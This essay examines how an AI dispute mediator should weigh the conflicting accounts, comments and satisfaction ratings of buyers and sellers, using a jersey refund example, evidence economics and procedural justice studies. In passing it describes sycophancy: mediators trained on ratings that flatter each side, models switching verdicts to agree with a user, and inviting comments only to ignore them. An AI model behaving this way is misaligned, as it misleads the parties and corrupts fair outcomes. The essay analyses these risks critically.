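# How an AI mediator should weigh feedback from opposing parties

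## Disputes, third parties and three kinds of feedback

Two people who cannot settle a dispute themselves often turn to a third party with no stake in the result, who either helps them agree or decides for them. Judges do this for the state. Mediators, arbitrators and the complaints departments of online marketplaces do it outside the courts, usually faster and for less money. In the past few years, language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to answer in ordinary language, have taken over parts of this work and, in some experiments, the mediator's whole role.

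Any third party depends on what the disputants provide. The complainant, who brings the complaint, and the respondent, who has to answer it, each describe what happened, react to proposals and often rate the service afterwards. Their accounts, reactions and ratings seldom agree. A human mediator handles these disagreements case by case, using experience and tact, but the developers of an AI mediator have to decide in advance, for thousands of disputes at once, how much weight to give each side's feedback.

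### Four processes

In mediation, the third party helps the disputants reach their own agreement and cannot impose one. According to the mediation notes of the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2021), each party usually gives the mediator a short paper with the history of the dispute, the issues and what it hopes to obtain. The mediator then meets the parties together or separately, and may recommend terms if they ask. UNCITRAL adds that fair treatment need not be equal, since one party may need more of the mediator's time than the other. Language models mostly assist human mediators. *Pressing Questions for the Use of AI in ADR*, by Sullivan, Shack and Henry, lists chatbots that coach the parties beforehand and assistants that summarise documents or generate settlement proposals. A model can also run the conversation itself. *From Moderation to Mediation* (2025),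 a study of quarrels on Reddit, splits that task into judging how fair and how heated an exchange is and writing messages to calm it. So even a mediator with no power to decide has to form some view of who is behaving reasonably.

In arbitration, the parties agree to submit their dispute to an arbitrator. According to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), neither party can then withdraw alone, and the arbitrator's decision, called the award, binds them both. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* (2025) describes a language model already used in disputes decided on documents alone. The parties file claims and evidence, the model summarises them, each party checks the summary of its own submissions, the model drafts an award, and a human arbitrator revises the draft and issues it. Both sides must opt in. The service began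 with construction disputes, and the association's *AI Arbitrator* page now lists commercial cases as well. In *DRAssist*, Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025) similarly used models to assist a human judge, at three levels of detail: naming the stronger party overall, accepting or rejecting each demand, and marking each argument as strong or weak.

An AI can go from helping the parties to deciding for them within a single case. *AI Mediation*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, describes a lease dispute in which the landlord wanted $550,000, the guarantor of the lease would pay no more than $120,000, and talks had stalled. The mediator, Myer Sankary, asked ChatGPT for a figure, kept the answer ($275,000) to himself, and asked both sides to accept it unseen if they still could not agree. They consented, resumed bargaining and settled at $270,000. If the talks had failed again,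 ChatGPT's figure would have ended the dispute, and the process would have been very much like arbitration.

Restorative justice is a process in which those harmed and those responsible discuss the harm and how to repair it. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2018)8 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2018), which covers criminal cases, requires free consent on both sides and a trained, impartial facilitator who puts neither the victim's interests nor the offender's first. It also calls for the parties to acknowledge the basic facts before they start. This normally excludes an alleged wrongdoer, meaning a respondent accused of causing harm that has been neither admitted nor established. A language model could help participants prepare, carry messages between people who would rather not meet, or write up what they agree. Running the meeting would be harder, because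 the facilitator has to be alert to each person's vulnerabilities and stop the process if someone's safety requires it, and a model that receives only typed text has little evidence of vulnerability or danger.

Online dispute resolution is negotiation, mediation or decision through a digital platform. The term has no universal definition, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The UNCITRAL Technical Notes on Online Dispute Resolution*, and covers processes ranging from complaints boards to arbitration. UNCITRAL's *Submission from the Inclusive Global Legal Innovation Platform on Online Dispute Resolution* (2026) distinguishes platforms built only for disputes, grievance systems inside marketplaces and social networks, and digital case management for traditional arbitration and mediation bodies. The grievance systems raise the sharpest doubts about independence, because the company that runs the marketplace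 is usually also actively involved in the complaint. A language model can do the intake on such a platform, asking what went wrong, sorting the complaint and suggesting a standard remedy. The sorting can decide the case, because a model that picks the category is choosing between two versions of events. Morton (2026), in *eBay's New AI Return Assistant Steers INAD Claims Toward Buyer Remorse*, alleges that eBay's assistant pushes complaints about items "not as described" into the category for buyers who have changed their minds, which puts their return protections at risk.

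### The wrong jersey

In an everyday marketplace dispute, a buyer might pay $75 for a basketball jersey and complain that the wrong one arrived. The seller might reply that the buyer misread the listing.

The story adapts a research role-play that Hale, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) wrote in *KODIS* to provoke real anger. Hale and Gratch (2026) later used it to test AI mediators in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*. In the KODIS version, volunteers playing the buyer read that the website clearly offered a Kobe Bryant jersey and that the seller has since removed Bryant's name from the page. Those playing the seller read that the website clearly said the jersey was not for a specific player. Both can therefore sincerely contradict each other, so a mediator can't infer from the contradiction that one of them is lying.

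The volunteers also bargained over apologies and over the hostile reviews that buyer and seller had posted about each other. Without those, the dispute comes down to the refund, and four settlements are possible. The buyer and the seller rate each from 0 to 10:

| Settlement | Buyer's rating | Seller's rating |
|---|---|---|
| A: full refund, buyer keeps the jersey | 10 | 2 |
| B: full refund once the buyer returns the jersey | 7 | 4 |
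| C: half refund, buyer keeps the jersey | 5 | 5 |
| D: no refund | 1 | 9 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 |

The ratings are invented, with values chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. The buyer ranks the settlements A, B, C, D from best to worst, and the seller ranks them in reverse. They agree only that any of the four settlements is better than no settlement.

The zeros in the last row need defending, at least for the seller, who also keeps the money if the dispute is never settled. Under D, the buyer has agreed to close the matter. Without an agreement, the dispute continues, and the seller has more messages to answer and perhaps a claim through the buyer's bank. Hale and Gratch also scored a walk-away as zero for both sides, although in the original study Hale and colleagues paid volunteers $0.70, out of a possible bonus of $3, when talks broke down. The choice of zero matters because a seller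 who loses nothing by stalling would rate "no agreement" well above zero and could easily refuse A, B and C.

### Accounts, comments on a draft, satisfaction ratings

The buyer and the seller can give a mediator three kinds of feedback, and "weight" means something different for each.

An account is what a party says happened, used as evidence about the facts. "The listing said Bryant" is an account. Its weight is credence, the probability that the mediator should assign to it after hearing both sides and checking any other evidence, such as a saved copy of the web page. When two accounts contradict each other, as when one party says the listing named Bryant and the other says it named nobody, a higher probability for one means a lower probability for the other. If the mediator finds them equally probable, it doesn't know which is true, and it should not treat the even split as a compromise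 between them.

A comment on a draft is a party's reaction to a proposed summary, settlement or decision before it is final. Its weight is how much it influences the text, which one can see by comparing the draft with the final version. Suppose the mediator's summary contains the sentence "The seller sent the wrong jersey," and the seller objects that this is the buyer's allegation. The mediator ought to change the sentence even if it thinks the seller is probably in the wrong, because the draft presents a claim as a finding. Comments of this sort need not conflict, since each party can correct the summary of its own case and both can get every change they ask for.

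The American Arbitration Association's system builds on this. The parties answer the question "Did I get it right?" about the model's summaries of their submissions, and the human arbitrator can see their answers, according to *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution*. The parties do not see the draft award, so they have a strong say over how their own case is stated but none over the wording of the decision. This seems sensible when the decision will bind somebody who dislikes it. In mediation, the parties need a say over the outcome too, because a settlement requires both to agree.

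A satisfaction rating is a score that a party gives to the process, the third party or the result. A rating given after the case has closed can't change anything for the person who gives it, but it can influence the third party's future behaviour and so affect people in later disputes. Collecting user feedback predates AI mediators. UNCITRAL's 2026 submission reports that some platforms continually review their human neutrals, partly through regular user feedback. When the mediator is a language model, ratings can also be used as training data.

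One message can carry more than one kind of feedback. "Two out of ten, you believed a liar" contains a rating and an account, and a mediator has to separate them before it can weigh either. It goes wrong when it lets the weight it gives one kind determine the weight it gives another. If a saved copy of the page shows that the seller did delete Bryant's name after the sale, the seller's account of the listing deserves almost no credence. The seller's complaint that the draft misquotes a message still deserves as much attention as before, because anyone can check it against the message. A low rating from the seller may still partly reflect whether the mediator gave both sides a chance to speak, along with annoyance at having lost. It is also an error to use a furious rating to decide what a web page said in the week of the sale, because the rating is very poor evidence of that.

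### How ratings train a model

The simplest way to shape an AI mediator is to give it written instructions, which requires no ratings from the parties. Hale and Gratch told their model to act "neutral" and to guide the parties towards a voluntary agreement. But instructions leave much undecided. Sullivan and colleagues ask whether a model should focus on settlement, attend to the relationship between the parties or encourage them to express emotion, and they note that a skilled human mediator may shift between these from case to case. A developer who trains on ratings lets the raters' scores determine such choices, often without anyone having considered them.

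The training has three steps. In the first, the model proposes settlements for many different disputes, and people rate each one with a number. Some developers instead ask people to pick the better of two outputs, but the rest of the procedure is much the same.

A party will score only one or two proposals, but the training may need scores for hundreds of thousands. So in the second step the developers train another model, the reward model, to predict the ratings people would give. They feed it the text of a dispute and a proposal, compare its predicted score with the score a person gave, and adjust the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, it can produce a plausible score for a proposal that no human has rated.

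In the third step, the main model drafts several proposals for a dispute, and the reward model scores each one. The training program then adjusts the main model to make high-scoring proposals more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The developers repeat this over a great many disputes, usually with a penalty that keeps the model from straying too far from how it wrote before.

This procedure never checks whether a rating was deserved. The reward model learns whatever helps predict the scores. If people rate a mediator higher when it takes their side, the main model will drift towards sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter its user more than the case warrants. A mediator has two users, and since it may meet them separately, it could flatter each in turn.

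Suppose only buyers fill in the survey after disputes like the one about the jersey. The reward model learns that a full refund without return scores 10 and no refund scores 1, but these ratings don't reflect what the listing said. The main model shifts towards full refunds in general, and some later seller bears the cost of one even though the customer really did misread the page. If only sellers respond, the main model shifts towards D instead. If both respond, the developers need a combination rule, a formula that turns several parties' ratings into one score or choice. When preferences are as opposed as these, the formula largely determines which settlement the model learns to propose.

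## What can be learned from two conflicting accounts

A mediator usually learns about a dispute from the people with the most to gain by misleading it. The buyer in the jersey dispute wants $75 back and the seller wants to keep it, so each has a reason to distort the story. Either account can still be good evidence if people give that account much more often when it is true than when it is false.

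### A complaint, then a document

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how much a complaint should change the mediator's estimate. Suppose that before reading anything, the mediator puts the chance that the seller is at fault at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. Suppose also that buyers are three times as likely to complain when the seller is at fault as when he is blameless. Multiplying the odds by that ratio gives 3 to 1, a 75% chance of fault. If refunds were so easy to get that buyers complained just as often about blameless sellers, the ratio would be 1 and the complaint would leave the estimate at 50%.

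The mediator now asks the seller for a document that supports him, such as a dated copy of the listing. We assume that 80% of blameless sellers could produce one, and that 10% of blameworthy sellers could too, perhaps because their copy predates a change to the page. If the seller produces it, the mediator multiplies the odds that he is to blame by 10/80, which gives 3 to 8, or a probability of about 27%. If he fails to produce it, the mediator multiplies them by 90/20, which gives 13.5 to 1, or about 93%. If the mediator never asks, the probability should stay at 75%, because the seller has not failed to produce anything.

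Apart from any moral claim the respondent has to be heard, asking also reduces mistakes. Out of 1,000 complaints, 750 concern sellers at fault and 250 concern blameless ones. A mediator that has to pick a side and never asks will decide against every seller and be wrong 250 times. One that asks will get the document from 200 blameless sellers and 75 who are at fault. If it sides with those 275 and against the rest, it wrongly clears 75 sellers and wrongly blames 50, for a total of 125 errors, half as many as without asking.

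### Why opposed parties reveal more

The seller in this example answers a request. Economists have also studied what parties reveal voluntarily when they can withhold checkable facts but cannot forge them. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2025) survey this work in *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms*, beginning with a single party. Suppose a seller knows the condition of a used jersey on a scale from 1 to 10 and can either prove the exact score or stay silent. A seller with a 10 will prove it, because silence would group that jersey with worse ones. A silent seller must then have a 9 at most, so a seller with a 9 will prove it too, and the same reasoning continues down the scale. A mediator that assumes the worst about anything left unproved therefore learns the truth without hearing from the buyer.

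A mediator who hears only from the seller has to know what the seller could have proved and what he wants. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition between parties doesn't generally make up for a mediator's lack of this knowledge. But when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition reduces the need for both prior knowledge and strategic sophistication. In a refund dispute, any fact that hurts the seller helps the buyer, so one of them will always want to reveal it, and the mediator only has to believe what they prove. The result requires both parties to know the facts and be able to prove them.

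Much weaker evidence can be enough if the parties speak in the right order. Ben-Porath and colleagues give an example, based on work by Lipman and Seppi, in which two lawyers dispute the size of a loss that both of them know. The first lawyer, who wants a high figure, has no evidence. The second, who wants a low one, can disprove any single false figure but can prove nothing else. The judge accepts the first lawyer's figure unless the second disproves it, in which case the judge accepts the second lawyer's figure. Suppose the true loss is $40. If the first lawyer claims $75, the second disproves it and says $5, which the judge accepts. If he claims $40, she can't disprove it, so he claims $40. An AI mediator could do the same by showing the complaint to the respondent and inviting a rebuttal, provided the complaint is specific enough to disprove.

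### Advocates or a neutral inquirer

The mediator could instead investigate for itself. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why one neutral investigator may gather less than two partisans. The argument assumes that an employer can reward investigators only according to the decision that follows, not for their effort or for each item they find. Suppose an investigator earns a bonus when her findings change the outcome, and she has just found a message that helps the buyer. If she keeps looking and finds one that helps the seller, the two cancel out, the outcome doesn't change, and she loses the bonus. She therefore has a reason to stop early or hide the second message, while an advocate who is paid to win for the seller has a strong reason to look for it. *Sequential Advocacy* (2003) builds on this and argues for having advocates search in turn, because what one finds affects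 whether the other keeps looking.

A language model receives no bonus, so this argument for advocates applies to it only weakly. Two other arguments apply better. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, weighed the parties' superior information against the inquirer's neutrality and found that neither system is always better. A model may be neutral, but the buyer and the seller have the emails. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, firmly favored hearing the parties, even when an arbitrator's own inquiries leave him as well informed, on average, as they are. His reason is that an arbitrator who hears the parties can choose which of them bears the burden of proof. The document request above works in the same way. It is informative because most blameless sellers could meet it.

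### Missing, forged and frightened evidence

Much of what parties tell a mediator is impossible to check. Economists call such statements cheap talk. *Information Acquisition* (Stephenson, 2011) explains that the further apart the speaker's and listener's interests are, the more the listener discounts what the speaker says. This is rational but wasteful, because the listener also discounts speakers who are telling the truth. Statements against the speaker's own interest are an exception. If the seller volunteers that he edited the page after the sale, the mediator should generally believe him, but should give much less credence to his insistence that the page never mentioned Bryant.

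Even checkable evidence can lose its value. Every case in the table starts from the 75% chance of fault estimated after the complaint, and the cases differ only in how many sellers produce the document.

| Situation | Blameless who produce it | Blameworthy who produce it | Chance of fault if produced | Chance of fault if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 80% | 10% | 27% | 93% |
| Few sellers keep copies | 20% | 10% | 60% | 77% |
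| Forgery is easy | 80% | 60% | 69% | 86% |
| Fear halves disclosure | 40% | 5% | 27% | 83% |

When few sellers keep copies, a seller's failure to produce one is almost no evidence against them. A mediator that treats a missing copy as a sign of guilt will mistreat people who simply keep poor records, and an individual selling from home probably keeps worse records than a company.

Fear has a subtler effect. In the last row, half of the sellers who hold the document keep it to themselves, perhaps because it also contains something embarrassing. The document is still equally strong evidence when a seller hands it over, but silence is weaker evidence of fault. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe similar models of costly disclosure, in which people come forward only if they gain at least as much as they lose. Some people may also be too afraid to complain, and a mediator never hears from them.

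Forgery makes the document itself less reliable. Vaccari (2023) analysed two opposed parties who can misreport at a cost, and found that they sometimes tell the truth and sometimes lie. When their reports conflict, the decision-maker knows that at least one is false but cannot always work out the truth. Sanchirico, in *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, worries less about forgery, and even concludes that unforgeable evidence is unlikely to be the best choice for a legal system. In his model, evidence is useful because its cost depends on how someone behaved. But his aim is to deter misconduct through fines, which doesn't require finding out what happened in a particular case. A mediator trying to establish what a listing said does have to find out, and so has more reason to worry about forgery.

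Unequal skill is a problem even when everyone has the same evidence. Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016), in *Adversarial Decision-Making*, modelled two parties who offer a court competing interpretations of shared evidence. If the court can always tell which interpretation fits better, both parties offer the best one, because any exaggeration would lose to a more plausible rival. If the court makes errors, the complainant's chance of winning is

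C^λ / (C^λ + R^λ),

where C and R measure how well the complainant's and the respondent's interpretations fit the evidence, and λ measures the court's accuracy. Suppose the complainant's fits three times as well. With λ at 0 the court is tossing a coin and she wins 50% of the time. With λ at 1 she wins 75% of the time, and with λ at 2, 90%. As long as a worse interpretation has some chance, both sides have a reason to exaggerate. If the evidence is lopsided, they exaggerate by different amounts, and the decisions lean towards whoever has the less likely and more extreme story. The bias shrinks as the court becomes more accurate or the evidence accumulates.

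### People who hear one side

A mediator that has heard only one party could in principle allow for the missing side. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) tested whether people do this in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*. They gave 137 students short versions of six legal cases. Some students read the background and one side's arguments, while others read the background and both sides' arguments. Each student estimated how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff after reading both sides. The experimenters repeatedly told those who read only one side that the jurors had more information than the students did, and the arguments contained no facts beyond those in the background.

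Students who read only the plaintiff's arguments guessed 12.3 votes on average, those who read only the defendant's guessed 9.5, and those who read both guessed 11.3. The students also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number. Those who read one side gave narrower ranges (10.4 votes wide, against 11.1 for those who read both), so they were more confident. But their guesses were no more accurate, and those who read only the plaintiff's side were less accurate. When 203 other students watched actors deliver longer arguments on video, the gap between the two one-sided groups grew from about 3 votes to 5. The bias was largest in evenly balanced cases, where a mediator most needs the second account.

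In the last experiment, a simple question narrowed the gap between the estimates of students who read only the plaintiff's arguments and those who read only the defendant's. Before estimating the votes, half of the 149 students had to say whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger. The gap was 2.7 votes in this group and 7.1 in the other. On average, the students expected the unseen arguments to be only slightly weaker, so Brenner and colleagues concluded that the main problem was a failure to think about the other side at all. The students had nothing at stake, and a mediator with a real case may be more careful. But in a real dispute, the missing side often has new facts as well as arguments.

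### Order, length and eloquence in language models

Hearing only one side can sway language models too. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had 20 model configurations judge 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The human judges had disagreed in every case, so there was no accepted right answer. Each model decided first from the facts alone, then again after reading an argument for the opposite result. The large commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) switched sides in 7% to 19% of trials, and the others in 29% to 93%. Some Claude models switched far more often when the prompt included their own earlier answer, which Suttle and Lillis attribute to sycophancy. They add that presenting arguments from both sides largely neutralises this effect, because there is no longer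 one user to agree with.

Hearing both sides created a different problem, because the order in which the parties were presented could change the verdict. In the main experiment, each model read the facts and an argument for each party, then named a winner. The researchers repeated some trials with the order of the parties and their arguments reversed, which should make no difference. The reversal changed the winner in 11% of trials for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 58% for GPT-5 nano on its lowest reasoning setting. Choosing winners by coin toss would have produced a change in about half. Eight of the 20 configurations consistently favoured one position, three favouring the party presented first and five the party presented second. Order affected the rest in no consistent direction, so an operator couldn't fix the problem by always letting the respondent go last.

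Suttle and Lillis found that the side with more separate arguments won significantly more often under five judge configurations but significantly less often under three. The quality of advocacy had a larger and more consistent effect. Four models of varying ability wrote the arguments, and three of them also served as judges. Each advocate was randomly assigned to a side in each case, so each would have won half the time if advocacy had made no difference. Depending on the judge, the stronger advocate won between 58% and about 70% of the time on average, and between 63% and over 90% of the time in the most unequal pairing.

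Some of that may reflect the substance of the arguments. When the researchers gave an advocate a summary of the arguments from the real case, it won more often than the same model without the summary in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin. But the judges also seem to have responded to something that lawyers would not. They consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, while neither of the two law graduates who compared the arguments ranked it last. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their judgments are an unreliable standard.

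Developers have released stronger models since these experiments. The cases were also chosen to be hard, and models would probably change their decision with the order of the accounts less often in a refund dispute that depends on what one web page said. Still, an operator can cheaply run every case in both orders and, if the winner changes, treat the case as undecided and ask for more evidence. This doesn't correct for eloquence, because the more eloquent party may win both times. A seller who has a newer model write his account could beat a buyer who uses an older one or writes her own. Asking both parties the same specific questions about dates, messages and documents might reduce the influence of style.

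## What a satisfaction rating measures

Parties usually know how the case turned out when they rate the mediator. Suppose the seller in the jersey dispute has to refund the $75 and gives the mediator 2 out of 5. He might resent losing the money, or he might have been sure he would win. The mediator might have ignored a screenshot he sent. The seller might never give more than 3, or he might have been having a bad day. Only the ignored screenshot is clearly the mediator's fault, but the rating is the same in every case.

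### The parts of a rating

A simple model treats a rating as a sum:

rating = base + outcome + surprise + treatment + habit + chance

A satisfaction rating has six parts. The base is an average score, the same for everyone. Outcome is the effect of outcome favourability, which is how far the result gave the party what it wanted, whether or not the result was fair. Surprise is the effect of doing better or worse than the party expected. Treatment covers respect and voice, the opportunity to state one's case. Habit is how generously the party usually rates, and chance is everything else, such as mood or a misplaced click.

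Two buyers who accept the same half refund from the same courteous mediator could then give very different ratings. The numbers here are invented:

| Part | Buyer who expected a full refund | Buyer who expected nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Outcome | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Surprise | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| Treatment | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Habit | −0.5 | +0.4 |
| Chance | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| Rating | 2.0 | 5.0 |

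An operator who wants to know how well a mediator treats people needs the +0.5, which is the same for both buyers. Chance is the easiest part to remove, because it averages out. If single ratings typically stray about 1 point from the mean, an average of 25 ratings will be off by about 0.2 and an average of 400 by about 0.05. Habit averages out too if all mediators get a similar mix of raters. A platform can also estimate the habit of a company that rates dozens of disputes, but not that of a buyer who rates one. Outcome and surprise are harder to remove. If one mediator's raters win more often than another's, collecting more ratings will not remove the resulting difference between the mediators' averages.

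The sum is a simplification, because one part can change another. Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014) write in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* that having a voice in a process makes people think they will get what they want. Letting the seller speak may therefore raise his rating because he feels better treated, but if he then loses, his surprise may lower it.

### Being heard

The classic evidence that people value having a say for its own sake is a laboratory experiment. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Lind, Kanfer and Earley gave 179 students a task with a performance goal. Some students could comment before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards, and the rest not at all. Those who commented beforehand judged the procedure fairest, but those who commented afterwards, when they could no longer affect the goal, still judged it fairer than did those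 who had no say. A sense of control explained only part of the benefit of commenting.

This is encouraging for a mediator who has to disappoint people, but it also means a mediator could improve its ratings by inviting comments and ignoring them. MacCoun's (2005) review of three decades of research, *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, calls procedural fairness a "double-edged sword".

Litigants have more at stake than students with a goal to meet, and they too seem to care about treatment. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (1990), Lind, MacCoun and colleagues interviewed people whose personal injury cases had ended in a trial, an arbitration hearing, a settlement conference with a judge or a private settlement between the two sides. The litigants considered trials and arbitration fairer than private settlements, apparently because they felt that their case got more respect in a hearing. Their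 judgments of fairness and their satisfaction with the outcome depended on whether the procedure met their own standards of fairness and whether the result and the cost matched their expectations, and had little to do with the objective result, the cost or the delay. They were less satisfied with the results of judges' settlement conferences than with those of private settlements, because the conference results more often fell short of their expectations. *The Perception of Justice* (Lind, MacCoun and colleagues, 1989), a fuller report on the project published by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, concluded that courts would improve perceived justice more by changing the tone of the process than by cutting costs or delay.

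A Dutch study compared how fair treatment and favourable results relate to trust in judges. In 2015, researchers questioned 483 people attending hearings at a district court about traffic fines, minor crimes and decisions by public authorities, mostly on benefits. After their hearings, the litigants rated how fairly the judge had treated them, how favourable the result was and how much they trusted the judge, all on seven-point scales. Among the 241 who knew their result and answered the relevant questions, perceived treatment accounted for about 40% of the variation in trust, and outcome favourability for about 6%. Each extra point for fair treatment was associated with an extra 0.75 points of trust among litigants with relatively unfavourable results, and 0.51 among those with relatively favourable ones. But this difference explained only about 1% of the variation in trust, and when the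 researchers analysed each type of case separately, they found it only for traffic fines.

### Winners and losers

Data from organisations that handle complaints seem to contradict this, because people who win report much more satisfaction than people who lose. The Communications Ombudsman's *Customer Satisfaction data* for the second quarter of 2026 give a satisfaction score of 81.2% among British phone and broadband customers whose complaints it upheld, and 39% among those whose complaints it did not. The scores for the previous quarter were 82.4% and 33%. Britain's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO) investigates complaints about government departments and the National Health Service. Its *Complainant feedback survey 2015-16* found that the service satisfied 92% of people who won, 69% of those who won in part and 41% of those who lost.

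The gap between winners and losers remains when a survey asks about the process alone. The U.S. Chamber Institute for Legal Reform's *Arbitration* (2005) surveyed 609 people who had been through binding arbitration and found that 72% of winners were very satisfied with the fairness of the process, against 14% of losers. The institute belongs to a business lobby that favours arbitration, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the losers' discontent. Losers did distinguish somewhat between process and result, since 40% were at least moderately satisfied with the fairness of the process and only 21% with the fairness of the outcome. Resolution Systems Institute, an American organisation that studies court mediation, describes a similar pattern in a group of court programmes. Between 89% and 94% of participants were satisfied with the fairness of the process and between 51% and 71% with the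 outcome, but the two kinds of satisfaction were highly correlated.

Outcomes strongly affect how fair a decision seems, even to people who are not parties to the dispute. *Does Procedural Fairness Impact Public Perception of Judicial Opinions?* (Robinson and Evans, 2025) reports two experiments. In the first, 861 Americans watched a video of a police chase, and in the second, 1,785 watched a video of a protest outside an abortion clinic. Participants then read a news story about a court ruling, with an extract from the judges' opinion. The researchers randomly varied which side won and whether the opinion was even-handed, admitting that the case was difficult and crediting the losing side with a good point, or one-sided, calling the answer obvious. Even-handed reasoning raised perceived fairness by 5% in the first experiment and 3% in the second, while agreeing with the result raised it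 by 20% and 33%.

These figures probably understate how much treatment matters to a party in a dispute. The readers had no case of their own, so nobody had listened to them or ignored them. About a third failed the questions that checked whether they had noticed the style of reasoning, and the style had a larger effect on those who passed. The researchers also could not assign agreement at random, so some readers may have agreed with the result because the opinion seemed fair. Robinson and Evans suggest that procedure counts for less when a ruling touches on people's political or cultural identity, which a dispute about a jersey seldom does.

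The studies of litigants may exaggerate how much treatment matters, because people's opinions of their treatment depend partly on the result. The Dutch researchers questioned some of the litigants in administrative cases twice, after the hearing and again after the written judgment arrived. The litigants' average score for fair treatment fell from 5.81 to 5.45, although they were rating the same hearing. Fading memories may explain some of the fall. But if bad news lowers people's scores for treatment, part of the 40% that the study attributed to treatment is an effect of the outcome. The litigants also rated treatment and trust on the same questionnaire, so generous raters would tend to give high marks for both, which would also strengthen the link between them.

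Expectations explain much of the remaining conflict in the evidence. Lind and MacCoun's interviews showed little connection between ratings and objective results, but people also judge a result against what they hoped for. A claimant who receives $20,000 may feel that she has lost if she hoped for $50,000, and will feel that she has won if she hoped for $5,000. Most people who take a complaint to an ombudsman presumably think they are in the right, so a rejection is both a bad outcome and a bad surprise, which would explain why their ratings differ so much from the winners'.

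Expectations about the procedure also affect ratings. The legal scholar Donna Shestowsky surveyed 335 litigants in three American courts soon after their cases began and interviewed them when the cases ended. *The Effect of Attendance on Litigant Perceptions of Fairness* (Shack, 2020) reports that litigants who had started with a low opinion of the procedure rated it fairer if they attended than if they stayed away, while those who had started with a high opinion rated it less fair if they attended. One possible reason for the lower ratings, according to Shestowsky, is that some lawyers raise their clients' hopes too high.

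### When the two sides disagree about the mediator

Most surveys of this kind ask only the complainant. PHSO also asks the organisations it investigates. Between April and June 2025, PHSO recorded these answers:

| Question | Complainants agreeing | Organisations agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Had the opportunity to explain their side | 60% | 94% |
| Caseworker took their information into account | 48% | 94% |
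| Satisfied with the time taken | 38% | 69% |
| Satisfied with the service overall | 40% | 88% |

The ratings don't show whether the caseworkers favour organisations, because complainants may also be less satisfied if they lose more often or have more at stake. A hospital's complaints manager who deals with the ombudsman every month knows what to expect and doesn't take a finding personally, while a bereaved relative may have only one case and care about it enormously.

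More specific questions may help. In an interview with the Pew Charitable Trusts, *Researchers Can Help Courts Understand Whether Litigants Think the Civil Legal System* (2021), Shestowsky recommends asking separately about voice, neutrality, respect and trust. Yet the first question in the table is about as specific as a survey question can be, and the two sides still differ by 34 points. For that question, an AI mediator's transcript is better evidence than the survey, because it records how often the mediator asked each party for information, how long it gave them to reply and whether its summary included what they sent. If the transcript shows equal opportunities and one side still reports having had none, the operator should first suspect that this side is disappointed, or perhaps that it did not understand the instructions.

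### Two mediators

Because winners rate higher, a mediator's average depends on how many of its raters won. Count as a winner anyone who got most of what they asked for, and consider two mediators:

| | Share of winners among raters | Winners' mean rating | Losers' mean rating | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator X | 80% | 4.5 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Mediator Y | 50% | 4.6 | 3.4 | 4.0 |

X's overall mean is 0.8 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 3.0 = 4.2, and Y's is 0.5 × 4.6 + 0.5 × 3.4 = 4.0. Y gets higher ratings than X from both winners and losers, but has a lower overall mean. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. An operator who kept the mediator with the higher mean would wrongly keep X, and a model trained on these ratings would learn to imitate X.

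If every dispute had one winner and one loser, and both always gave ratings, half of X's raters would be winners. A share of 80% suggests that the platform surveys only one side or that losers tend not to reply. The arbitration survey had a similar imbalance, with 48% of respondents saying that the arbitrator had ruled for them and 17% saying that the arbitrator had ruled for the other side. This may be because the survey reached mostly individuals, and many of their opponents were businesses.

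The remedy is to compare the two mediators' ratings separately among winners and among losers, then combine the two groups in the same proportions for both mediators. With half winners and half losers, X scores 3.75 and Y 4.0. With 80% winners, X scores 4.2 and Y 4.36. Y scores higher whatever the proportions, because it leads in both groups. If X had led among winners and Y among losers, the operator would have had to decide which group's opinion mattered more.

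The groups also need to be large enough. Suppose ratings within each group have a standard deviation of about 1 point. With 20 losers for each mediator, the difference between the two groups' means has a standard error of about 0.3, so Y's lead of 0.4 could easily be luck. With 200 each, the standard error is 0.1, and luck is unlikely to explain the lead.

### When the outcomes are biased

The comparison assumes that each mediator's winners deserved to win. Suppose a third mediator, Z, hears 100 disputes, and the evidence favours the buyer in 50 and the seller in 50. Z is biased towards buyers and settles 80 of the disputes in their favour, so 30 sellers lose cases they should have won. If everyone gives a rating, Z is still rated by 100 winners and 100 losers, just as an accurate mediator would be. If Z is as courteous as Y, its winners give 4.6, its losers give 3.4, and it ties with Y at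 4.0. The ratings would reveal Z's bias only if the 30 wronged sellers were noticeably angrier than people who deserved to lose, many of whom also believe they were wronged.

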